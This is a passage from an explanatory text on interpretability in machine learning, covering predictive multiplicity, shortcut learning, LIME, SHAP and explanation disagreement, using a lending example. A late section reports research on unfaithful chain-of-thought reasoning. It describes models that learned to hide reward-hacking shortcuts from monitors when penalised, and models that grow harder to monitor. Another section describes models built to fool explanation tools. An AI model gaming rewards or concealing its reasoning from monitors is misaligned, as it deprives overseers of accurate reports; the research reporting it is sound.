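Models A and B have the same accuracy but disagree about 200 people. Because the decision is yes or no, exactly one model is right about each of these people, and A and B are each right about 100. Two equally accurate models always split their disagreements evenly like this. If both models made 60 of the same errors, they would disagree about 80 people and each would be right about 40.

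The lender knows the correct answer for these 1,000 people because their loans have ended. Where the models disagreed about them, each was right half the time. If the models disagree about a new applicant, the lender cannot justify a refusal by citing its model's 90 per cent accuracy, because the model that would have approved the loan is equally accurate.

Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if engineers replaced their model with one competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one of the competitors. A competitor is any model whose error rate is at most ε above that of the original. If the original has the lowest error rate *R* of any model of its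 type, then

discrepancy ≤ 2*R* + ε.

With an error rate of 10 per cent and ε = 0, two models can disagree on at most 20 per cent of cases, so the 200 disagreements are the worst case. Ambiguity can be higher. Marx and colleagues give an example of 100 people in four groups of 25 and four models, each wrong about a different group. Switching from one model to another changes 50 predictions, but all 100 people would get a different prediction from at least one other model.

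Real data fall between these extremes. Marx and colleagues trained a linear model on a public dataset of 5,380 American defendants to predict who would be arrested again. Its error rate was 32.7 per cent, so the formula with ε = 1 percentage point gives a maximum discrepancy of about 66 per cent. They found a discrepancy of 17 per cent. Ambiguity was 44 per cent, and across eight such datasets it ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. Ambiguity can also differ between groups. In a dataset on violent crime, it affected 72.9 per cent of African-American defendants and 37.2 per cent of white defendants.

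Models with the same accuracy score can make their predictions for very different reasons. Two of the models for the 5,380 defendants had the same error rate, to a tenth of a percentage point, on both the training and the test data, and they made the same prediction for nearly every defendant. One added 0.5 points for being 25 or younger and subtracted 16.3 for being female, so youth had almost no effect. The other added 10.3 and subtracted 9.7, which gave youth slightly more weight than sex. The two models made opposite predictions for at least one defendant.

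These linear models have 18 features and anyone can read them, but the conflict remains. Interpretability lets people see that they are choosing between two sets of reasons, which they could not see from the error rates.

The problem also affects models that make all the same yes-or-no decisions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two such models, where one estimates a person's risk at 9.3 per cent and the other at 40.0 per cent. If a lender sets interest rates by risk, that applicant would get a loan under either model but might pay far more for it under the second.

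### The same training, different reasons

Engineers may choose between models without noticing. Training usually involves random numbers, for instance to set a network's starting weights, so changing the random seed (the number that starts the sequence) can produce a different model from the same data and code. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that such models can behave very differently once conditions change.

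In one experiment, researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The versions differed only in their random seeds, and their accuracy ranged from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to a person named by profession or to someone else. The context determined the answer, so the pronoun's gender should not have mattered. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some versions therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, although all had nearly the same accuracy.

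D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten models trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, which again differed only in their random start. The models' AUCs varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of photographs did not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for ten models of skin disease. Accuracy varied across models for some skin types, but chance seemed an unlikely explanation for only one type (*p* = 0.03), and they call that analysis exploratory.

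Retraining with several seeds is an easy way to detect this kind of ambiguity, but it will not detect a bad reason that improves the score, because every version will tend to learn it.

### Good scores with bad reasons

The pneumonia model that Lipton described learned a pattern of this kind and rated asthmatic patients as low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the model to a mid-1990s research project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. A less accurate system that learned readable rules exposed the asthma pattern, which reflected the intensive care these patients usually received.

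The project rejected the neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. Its members knew how to correct the error about asthma, for example by removing that feature, but they worried about similar errors they had not found. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody would have known to correct it.

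Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It reached an AUC of 0.857, higher than the other methods they tried, and it had learned that asthma lowers risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and the team suspected the same cause. Removing the asthma pattern would make the model safer but would probably lower its score on these data, because the asthmatic patients in the test set died less often.

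Models that read chest X-rays can score well by recognising which hospital an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. The researchers also tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

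In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee investigated models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many developers had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so a model could succeed by telling the collections apart. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that the models still performed well on new images from the original source, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. The models had relied on features such as text markers and the patient's position. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models and found that changing the data made a large difference, unlike changing the architecture.

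Researchers are still finding such cases. Ramadan and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from diagnostic codes alone, and a logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976. The codes that most strongly predicted death included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". Hospitals finalise diagnostic codes only after the patient has left or died, so a doctor could not use the model during the admission. The database's documentation warns against using the codes this way, but 37 of the 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission had used them. The lender could make the same mistake with a feature such as "number of calls from the collections department", which would predict defaults very accurately because the calls start after a borrower stops paying.

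In March 2026, the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* described a study of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. Deep-learning models predicted genetic and other markers from microscope images with accuracy scores of just over 80 per cent. Tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess by eye, gave about 75 per cent. Some models seemed to predict a mutation by recognising another trait that often accompanies it. Their accuracy fell substantially among patients who all had that trait. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* reports that three types of network recognised treatment centres instead of cancers. When the training data from a centre covered only one of two lung cancers, the networks made far fewer errors on that cancer at that centre and more errors on the other.

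### Would better tests do the job?

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that people need interpretability when they cannot completely state what they want from a model. The paper distinguishes this incompleteness from uncertainty. A lender with only 200 past loans to learn from will get uncertain predictions, but statisticians can calculate how uncertain they are. If the lender wants a "fair" model and cannot list every form of unfairness in advance, no calculation will reveal what the list omits, though an explanation of the model's predictions may.

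For example, the pneumonia project's stated objective was to predict which patients died, but doctors needed to know who would die if the hospital sent them home. A high AUC shows that a model met its stated objective, and the asthma pattern helped the pneumonia model do so.

Krishnan would ask whether the project could have reached its goal another way, such as by improving the tests. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that go beyond an ordinary test set. Engineers can score subgroups separately, use data collected under different conditions, or change one thing about a case and see whether the prediction changes as it should. The table applies each to the four medical examples.

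| Bad reason | Scores within subgroups | Data from elsewhere | Changing one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers risk | Misses it | Catches it only if hospitals there treat asthma differently | Catches it |
| Signs of the hospital | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if testers alter the right sign |
| Codes from after discharge | Misses it | Misses it if hospitals there also add codes late | Misses it |
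| One cancer marker standing in for another | Catches it | Catches it only if the markers coincide less often there | Hard to do with an image |

The tests work well on the X-ray models. The pneumonia network had an overall AUC of 0.931, but it scored only 0.805 and 0.733 when the researchers tested it within each of the two hospital systems, where recognising the hospital did not help. For COVID-19, DeGrave's team swapped the text markers between positive and negative images and found that performance depended on them.

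Subgroup accuracy scores would not have exposed the asthma pattern. The model predicts few deaths among asthmatic patients, and few of them died, so it looks accurate for that subgroup. Testing whether these patients would be safe without hospital care would mean sending some of them home and counting the deaths, which would be unethical. The lender has a similar problem because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it can find out by approving a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse and accepting some losses.

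A tester can expose the asthma pattern even in a black box by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" for the same patient and seeing the predicted risk fall. With 46 features, a team could try this for every feature in an afternoon. But those features form 1,035 pairs that might interact, and the lender's 400 features form 79,800. Even if a program reports that asthma lowers the predicted risk, someone with medical knowledge has to recognise that this is wrong.

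The late diagnostic codes would pass this test, because a diagnosis of brain death should raise the predicted risk of death. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and checking whether each feature is available by then. A trial run on patients still in hospital would also reveal the problem, because their final codes would not exist yet.

Reading the model would have been quicker in this case, since a doctor who saw "brain death" near the top of the list would ask when the hospital had recorded it. But on the same list, an acute sinus infection has an odds ratio of 37, so it multiplies the odds of death by 37 when the other codes stay the same. A reader can see this weight without knowing what explains it. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are another reason for caution, because people who saw a two-feature formula were no better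 at noticing its mistakes.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument therefore holds in a limited form. Tests can replace interpretability for any fault that somebody has thought of and can get data about. By reading a model, people may find faults that nobody has thought of, and they can then write a test for each one. Testing first also works well. DeGrave's team saw performance drop on outside images, then used explanation methods to find out what was wrong.

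### When a score is enough

Some systems do not need to be explained. Doshi-Velez and Kim name advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that work without explanations. They say explanations may be unnecessary either because errors have no significant consequences or because people have studied the problem so thoroughly in real use that they trust the system despite its imperfections. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, similarly expects a spam filter to raise fewer ethical problems than a system that detects cancer, and accepts that a lack of explainability may be tolerable in some uses.

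People can rely on a collision avoidance system without an explanation of its decisions, even though a mistake could kill hundreds of people, because the objective is easy to state and engineers can test the system against it for years. A high score seems to be enough when it measures nearly everything people care about and errors come to light. If a machine misreads a postcode, the letter goes to the wrong town and somebody notices. If it reads postcodes for a strange reason but almost never gets them wrong, the strange reason does no hidden harm.

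The lender's system is harder to check. If it wrongly approves a loan, the records show the error when the borrower defaults, but nothing reveals that a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could still reasonably rely on an accuracy score for smaller tasks in the same pipeline, such as sorting uploaded documents into payslips and bank statements, provided that staff correct any misfiled ones.

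### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

A lender that wants a readable model may still hesitate if it expects that model to make more mistakes. Caruana and colleagues write that engineers often have to trade accuracy against intelligibility, and Honegger writes that models with greater predictive power are usually less interpretable. The finance team in Vogelsang and Borg's interviews accepted a loss of accuracy.

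In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The argument mainly concerns data in rows and columns with meaningful features, like the lender's. Rudin observes that once engineers have prepared the features well, complex models often do no better on such data than much simpler ones. Engineers can also find faults in the data more easily when they can read the model, and correcting those faults can make the next version more accurate.

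If thousands of different models predict almost equally well, at least one of them may be simple, so predictive multiplicity is also a reason to look for one. Marx and colleagues cite work by Semenova and Rudin that uses the size of this set of good models to identify problems where simple models do well. Finding a simple model that predicts well can still be difficult. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)*, a survey Rudin co-wrote, lists the search for small, accurate decision trees and the study of the set of good models among its ten open challenges.

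Caruana and colleagues' own results support Rudin. They used generalised additive models (GAMs), which give each feature its own curve and add up the heights:

*g*(expected outcome) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *g* converts the expected outcome, such as a probability of death, to the scale on which the model adds up the features' contributions. Readers can see each curve on a graph. A GA²M also includes terms for a few pairs of features, which readers can view as heat maps. The table gives the AUCs for predicting deaths from pneumonia and readmissions within 30 days.

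| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM (readable) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M (readable) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (ensemble of trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (ensemble of trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA²M had the highest AUC for pneumonia and came within 0.0002 of the best for readmissions. Logistic regression did worse on both tasks, so a team that had tried it as its only readable model would have concluded that interpretability reduces predictive performance. A decade later, Ramadan and colleagues also found no loss from using a readable model. Their logistic regression scored 0.976, compared with 0.971 and 0.973 for two tree ensembles, though codes as revealing as "brain death" make the task easy for any model.

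Simpler models can be less accurate, even on tabular data. The neural networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by 0.09 on one pneumonia dataset. Barsacchi and colleagues' short fuzzy classifiers were also less accurate than very large trees, by an amount that varied with the dataset.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as interpretable. The pneumonia GA²M has 56 curves and heat maps, and the readmission data have thousands of attributes. Each curve is easy to read, so these models are largely decomposable in Lipton's sense, but nobody could work through thousands of curves to simulate a prediction. The fuzzy classifiers, by contrast, were limited to about 20 rules. A lender that only needs to inspect each feature's effect can therefore expect to lose less accuracy than one whose officers must calculate scores by hand.

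Rudin's argument for tabular data does not carry over directly to images, because their features are pixels, which mean nothing individually. In the Warwick comparison, the deep-learning models scored about five points more than tumour grade alone, which gives a rough idea of the stakes. But some of their accuracy came from shortcuts, and a hospital would lose that accuracy whenever the shortcut stopped working.

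No general rule about the trade-off fits this evidence, but the lender can measure the trade-off on its own data by training a good readable model and comparing it with its 500 trees. It should first remove any features that would not be available when it decides on a loan, such as calls from the collections department. Otherwise the trees might score higher because they make better use of those features, and the lender would give up a readable model for accuracy it could never have in practice.

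## Do explanations added afterwards fill the gap?

If the comparison favours the 500 trees, the lender will probably keep them and look for another way to make the system interpretable. Many teams add a separate tool that explains each decision after the model has made it. The best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, both produce a feature attribution, which gives features a share of the credit or blame for one prediction. A refusal letter can then name the features with the largest shares. These tools help engineers find faults, but the shares depend on settings that requirements rarely mention, and they don't show applicants what would change the decision.

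### LIME fits a simple model around one applicant

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box only for cases close to the one it is explaining. For a refused applicant, it works like this:

1. Create many made-up applicants by changing the real applicant's features slightly at random.
2. Run the black box on each of them and record the predicted risk of default.
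3. Give more weight to the made-up applicants who most resemble the real one.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded predictions. Its weights are the explanation.

If *f* is the black box, *g* the surrogate and *π(z)* the weight of made-up applicant *z*, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

Σ *π(z)* × (*f(z)* − *g(z)*)² + Ω(*g*),

where the sum runs over the made-up applicants and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of the surrogate.

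The explanation depends on how far the made-up applicants are from the real one. Suppose an applicant spends 41 per cent of their income on debt. With everything else fixed, the trees predict a risk of 20 per cent if that share is 35 per cent or less, and 45 per cent if it is higher. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the tool uses five applicants, the real one and four made-up ones, and weights them equally.

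| Debt shares tried | Predicted risks | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37, 0.39, 0.41, 0.43, 0.45 | 45% for all five | 0 |
| 0.31, 0.36, 0.41, 0.46, 0.51 | 20%, then 45% for the other four | 1 point of risk per percentage point of debt |

According to the explanation from the narrow range, debt makes no difference, while the one from the wide range implies that every percentage point affects the predicted risk. Neither line shows that the applicant could reduce that risk by 25 points by lowering the debt share to 0.35.

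### SHAP divides up the prediction

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, adapting a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average.

Suppose the tool predicts the average risk, 10 per cent, when it has no data about the applicant. The prediction is 30 per cent with only the missed payments, 20 per cent with only the income, and 50 per cent with both. Missed payments therefore add 20 points if they are added first and 30 points if they are added after income. The average, 25 points, is their Shapley value. Income adds 10 or 20 points depending on the order, so its Shapley value is 15 points. The two values add up to the whole rise of 40 points.

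With *n* features, the share of feature *j* is

*φⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j* added) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *j*. Here |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the tool is given only those features. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. With two features, it is always ½.

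The lender's 400 features form 2⁴⁰⁰ sets, a number with 121 digits, so no computer can go through them all. SHAP software instead samples the sets or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

### What does "unknown" mean?

A tool that hides an applicant's income still has to give the model some value for income, and engineers can choose that value in several ways. Suppose the model uses only the two features above, and 100 past applicants divide as follows.

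| | Low income | Adequate income |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed payments** | 12 people, risk 50% | 8 people, risk 25% |
| **No missed payments** | 8 people, risk 12.5% | 72 people, risk 1.4% |

The applicant has missed payments and a low income. To hide the income, the tool can substitute the income of each of the 100 people in turn and average the predictions. Twenty of them have a low income, so the average is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30 per cent. The tool can also use only the 20 people who missed payments, as this applicant did. Twelve of those have a low income, so the average is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40 per cent. Or it can use a single reference applicant who has neither problem, which gives 25 per cent. The tool hides missed payments in the same way.

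| Source of the substitute value | Missed payments only | Income only | Share of missed payments | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 30% | 20% | 25 | 15 |
| Applicants who match on the known feature | 40% | 35% | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| One reference applicant | 25% | 12.5% | 31 | 18 |

All three rows apply the Shapley formula correctly to the same model and applicant. The last row adds up to 49 points instead of 40 because it starts from the reference applicant's risk of 1.4 per cent. Any of them would satisfy a requirement that "the system shall explain each decision with SHAP values".

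None of these choices is clearly right. Substituting values from all applicants can create people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Using only matching applicants avoids this, but it can give a large share to a feature that has no effect on the prediction, as shown in work that *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites. For example, the model might ignore postcodes, but if people in one postcode tend to have low incomes, knowing the postcode raises the expected risk, so the method gives the postcode a share of that risk.

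The choice may also depend on the software. The lender would probably use TreeSHAP because it is a fast version of SHAP for tree ensembles. Leblanc notes that TreeSHAP defines *v* differently from the original work on SHAP, which changes what the shares mean, and that the person presenting them could easily overlook this. Leblanc also quotes a warning that TreeSHAP can give a non-zero share to a feature with no influence on the prediction.

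### When explanation tools disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse the loan and another showed it as a reason to grant it.

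Almost all of them thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. LIME's numbers are slopes and SHAP's are shares of a total, so a difference between them need not mean that either is wrong. The data scientists looked instead at which features came top, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures. The simplest is

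feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*.

They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One dataset described American defendants with seven features. When the methods explained a neural network's predictions on this dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for at least several defendants, which means that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement scores were higher, but they could not fall below 0.6, because the researchers compared the top five of seven features and any two such lists share at least three.

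Disagreement was generally stronger for a German credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger again for news articles, where every word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words held the same position in both methods' rankings. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP that works with any model shared 95 per cent of their top features when both divided the picture into large regions, but two other methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

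Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 25 researchers and practitioners about how they resolve disagreements between explanation methods. Fourteen had met the problem in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, five had no way to resolve it, and two proposed using a measure such as fidelity. The paper's summary combines the first two groups and reports them as 86 per cent, a figure based on only 14 people.

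When participants had to choose between two conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one matched their intuition better. Intuition is a poor basis for choosing if the explanation is meant to show where the model departs from common sense. An auditor who expects income to matter would prefer the tool that ranks income first, even if the model hardly uses income.

### A share is not a prediction of what would change

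An applicant who reads that missed payments contributed 25 points may expect the risk to fall from 50 to 25 per cent once the missed payments are off the record. In the two-feature model above, it would fall to 12.5 per cent. The Shapley value averages the effect of missed payments with the income known and with it unknown, but the applicant's income stays low.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a share is not even guaranteed to have the right sign, as it does in that example. They studied methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the share it would get on its own.

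An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how a small change in a feature would affect the prediction. Suppose a model uses only income, and predicts a risk of 50 per cent for this applicant and 10 per cent on average. Income must then receive all 40 points of the difference, whether a slightly higher income would lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, because the points depend only on the prediction and the average.

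The general theorem concerns any rule for inferring a model's behaviour from a feature's share, such as "if the share is positive, increasing the feature increases the risk". Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of a correct answer for models with one kind of behaviour, and sensitivity its worst-case chance for models with the opposite kind. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

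The theorem requires that the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and that the comparison data include some values outside the range the applicant is asking about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and follow various straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and for them the attributions do reveal how the model behaves. The lender's trees predict in steps, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, but the one-feature argument does.

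A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, including one about credit approval. They then used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The networks were small and the experiments included no tree ensembles, so the lender can't assume its own results would be equally poor.

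Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that drew such a conclusion from SHAP, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival in the trial. They suggest running the model again with different inputs instead. For the applicant with a debt share of 0.41, the lender could try 0.40, 0.39 and so on. The sixth run, at 0.35, would show the risk falling to 20 per cent. This takes a fraction of a second and answers the applicant's question directly. It becomes slow when many features change together, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

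Retraining causes a further problem if two features carry nearly the same information, such as declared income and the salary payments in a bank account. One trained model may rely mainly on declared income and an equally accurate one mainly on the salary payments. A faithful ranking would have to put a different feature first for each model, so it could not stay the same after retraining, as a stable ranking must. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation, where a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. The lender could give up completeness and report the two features as tied, which would probably be more useful to an applicant than a reason that can change with each retraining.

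Some explanations hardly depend on what the model has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed "sanity checks" for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered for a prediction. One check compares a normal model with one trained on random labels. In an example with handwritten digits that Leblanc reproduces, the maps for both models trace the outline of a zero. A viewer would conclude that both models had learned its shape, although the one trained on random labels had learned nothing about digits. The lender could run the same check by shuffling the outcomes of its past loans, retraining the trees and comparing the explanations. If officers can't tell which explanations belong to the shuffled model, the explanations don't show them what the real model learned.

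### The tools find real faults

Explanation tools have nevertheless exposed faults that accuracy scores missed. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but identified wolves by the snow in the background. DeGrave's team also used explanation methods to find out why its COVID-19 models failed on X-rays from other hospitals.

An engineer looking for faults can tolerate a lot of error in an explanation tool. If the tool highlights a patch of snow in a photo, the engineer can change the background and see whether the model's answer changes. If the highlight was misleading, the engineer has lost an hour. A refused applicant usually has no access to the model and can't run any test, so the same error in a letter explaining the refusal may lead them to fix something that made no difference.

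Engineers can also measure how well some explanations match the model. Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity as how accurately an interpretable model imitates a black box. The calculation is the same as for accuracy, with the black box's output in place of the true outcome:

fidelity = (number of cases where *g(xᵢ)* = *f(xᵢ)*) / *n*.

Fidelity is easier to test than accuracy because the lender can find out immediately what its own trees predict for any applicant, real or invented, but has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. A specification could require that a surrogate give the same decision as the trees for at least 95 per cent of a stated set of applicants, and two testers would get the same result.

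The fidelity figure still depends on whether the testers compare decisions or predicted risks. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 33 per cent. For the wide range of debt shares in the LIME example, the fitted line predicts risks of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 per cent. It gives the right decision for all five applicants, so its fidelity on decisions is 100 per cent, even though four of the five risks are wrong by 5 or 10 points.

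SHAP values are harder to test in this way because they describe one prediction and make no predictions about other applicants. Checking that the shares add up to the prediction doesn't help, because they add up in all three rows of the earlier table. The lender could instead remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much worse it gets. Krishna and colleagues object that people often use explanation tools on models they cannot access, but the lender owns its model.

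A tester should also consider whether anyone has an interest in fooling the tool. Krishna and colleagues cite 2020 work in which Slack and colleagues demonstrated attacks on LIME and SHAP. Both tools query the model with made-up cases, many of them unrealistic. A dishonest lender could build a model that recognises such cases and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. Neither the explanations nor a fidelity score based on the same made-up cases would then reveal the discrimination.

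### High fidelity does not make an explanation understandable

A complete copy of the 500 trees has perfect fidelity but is just as hard to read. Honegger points out that it is also trivial to produce an explanation that is easy to understand but has no connection to the prediction. The lender therefore needs separate tests for whether an explanation matches the model and whether people can use it.

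An explanation can be short and exact and still be useless to its reader. In the LIME example with the narrow range, the fitted line is flat at 45 per cent and matches the trees perfectly for all five applicants. The explanation, "small changes in your debt share make no difference", is true. But the applicant wants to know what would make a difference, and a change that would is just outside the range.

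Attributions also leave out how the model uses a feature. Leblanc repeats an analogy by Rudin and colleagues, in which an estate agent says a house's price comes from its roof and backyard. The buyer still doesn't know whether the roof is good or bad. The lender's letter would have the same fault if it listed "length of credit history" as the main reason without saying whether the history was too short or contained something damaging.

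According to Krishna and colleagues, a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues found that even data scientists did not understand interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. An officer who has never heard of a Shapley value will probably read "25 points" as the amount the applicant would gain by having no missed payments. The lender can check this by asking officers to predict the risk without missed payments and comparing their answers with the model's.

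### When a language model writes its own reasons

Suppose the lender adds a language model that reads applicants' letters and bank statements and decides whether each person has a "stable income". The lender now has a second model to explain, and tracing attributions back through several models is itself difficult. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text reads like a loan officer's notes, so the lender might file it as the explanation.

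A model's chain of thought differs from a LIME or SHAP explanation because the model writes it while working towards the answer, and the answer can depend on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can therefore monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They add that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile. A model can leave out what determined its answer and still write a convincing argument.

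Researchers can test for omissions by adding a hint to a question. If the model follows the hint but its reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is unfaithful. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot repeated an earlier experiment like this on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without saying so. When using the hint required computation, the rate of unfaithful cases was close to the baseline, probably because a model has to write out a long calculation to do it but can follow a simple hint without writing anything. Deciding whether a letter describes a stable income is probably closer to the simple case, so the lender should expect omissions.

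Training can make them more common. Google released a long safety report in October 2026 alongside its announcement *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The report describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score from the training program without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

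| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled, yet anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The reasoning still mentioned most shortcuts at the end of training, so it remained useful as a warning. But even at the start it had left out one shortcut in nine, so the lack of a mention never proved that the model had taken no shortcuts.

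The lender might make the same mistake by training its language model to write reasons officers approve of. If officers dislike reasons that refer to an applicant's neighbourhood, the model may learn to stop mentioning neighbourhoods while still using them.

The problem may be growing as models improve. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed a measure of how much a model's reasoning reveals, using tests based on interventions, on the process behind an answer and on properties of the outcome. Developers can use it to track whether the reasoning becomes less informative. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's recent Astra model, reports that monitoring its reasoning is substantially less effective than for the earlier Sol. Astra can do more without writing anything down, and it has more control over what it writes. The commentary quotes OpenAI's Jakub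 Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Dhoot's reassuring result for complex hints may therefore not last, because later models may be able to do the same calculations without writing them out.

The lender can test its own system without knowing how faithful written reasoning is in general. It could submit the same letter under two different names or addresses and compare the ratings over a few hundred pairs. If the ratings change more often than when it submits an identical letter twice, and the written reasons never mention the name or address, the reasons are leaving out something that affected the decision.

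## How does a growing pipeline make explanation harder?

Each year, the lender's system will have more past loans to learn from, and engineers will probably connect new data sources and models to the pipeline. According to *Quality Assurance Technologies of Big Data Applications*, the 2020 review of research in the field, as the amount of data grows, an application gradually becomes more complex and therefore harder to interpret.

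A growing pipeline can make explanation harder in several ways. A model may become larger because it trains on more records. Features may lose their meaning as engineers combine and process more sources. The parts of the pipeline may also become dependent on each other, so that nobody can explain one part without knowing what the others did. Of these, only the growth of the model follows directly from having more records, and it is the easiest to prevent.

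### Trees that keep growing after accuracy levels off

If the lender trains a decision tree without a size limit, ten million past loans will probably produce a larger tree than one million. Oates and Jensen studied this relationship on 19 public datasets in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997). They tried five methods of pruning, which removes branches that do not seem to improve a tree's predictions. For each dataset, they trained trees on increasing shares of the data, in steps of 5 per cent, to find where accuracy stopped rising and whether the trees kept growing after that.

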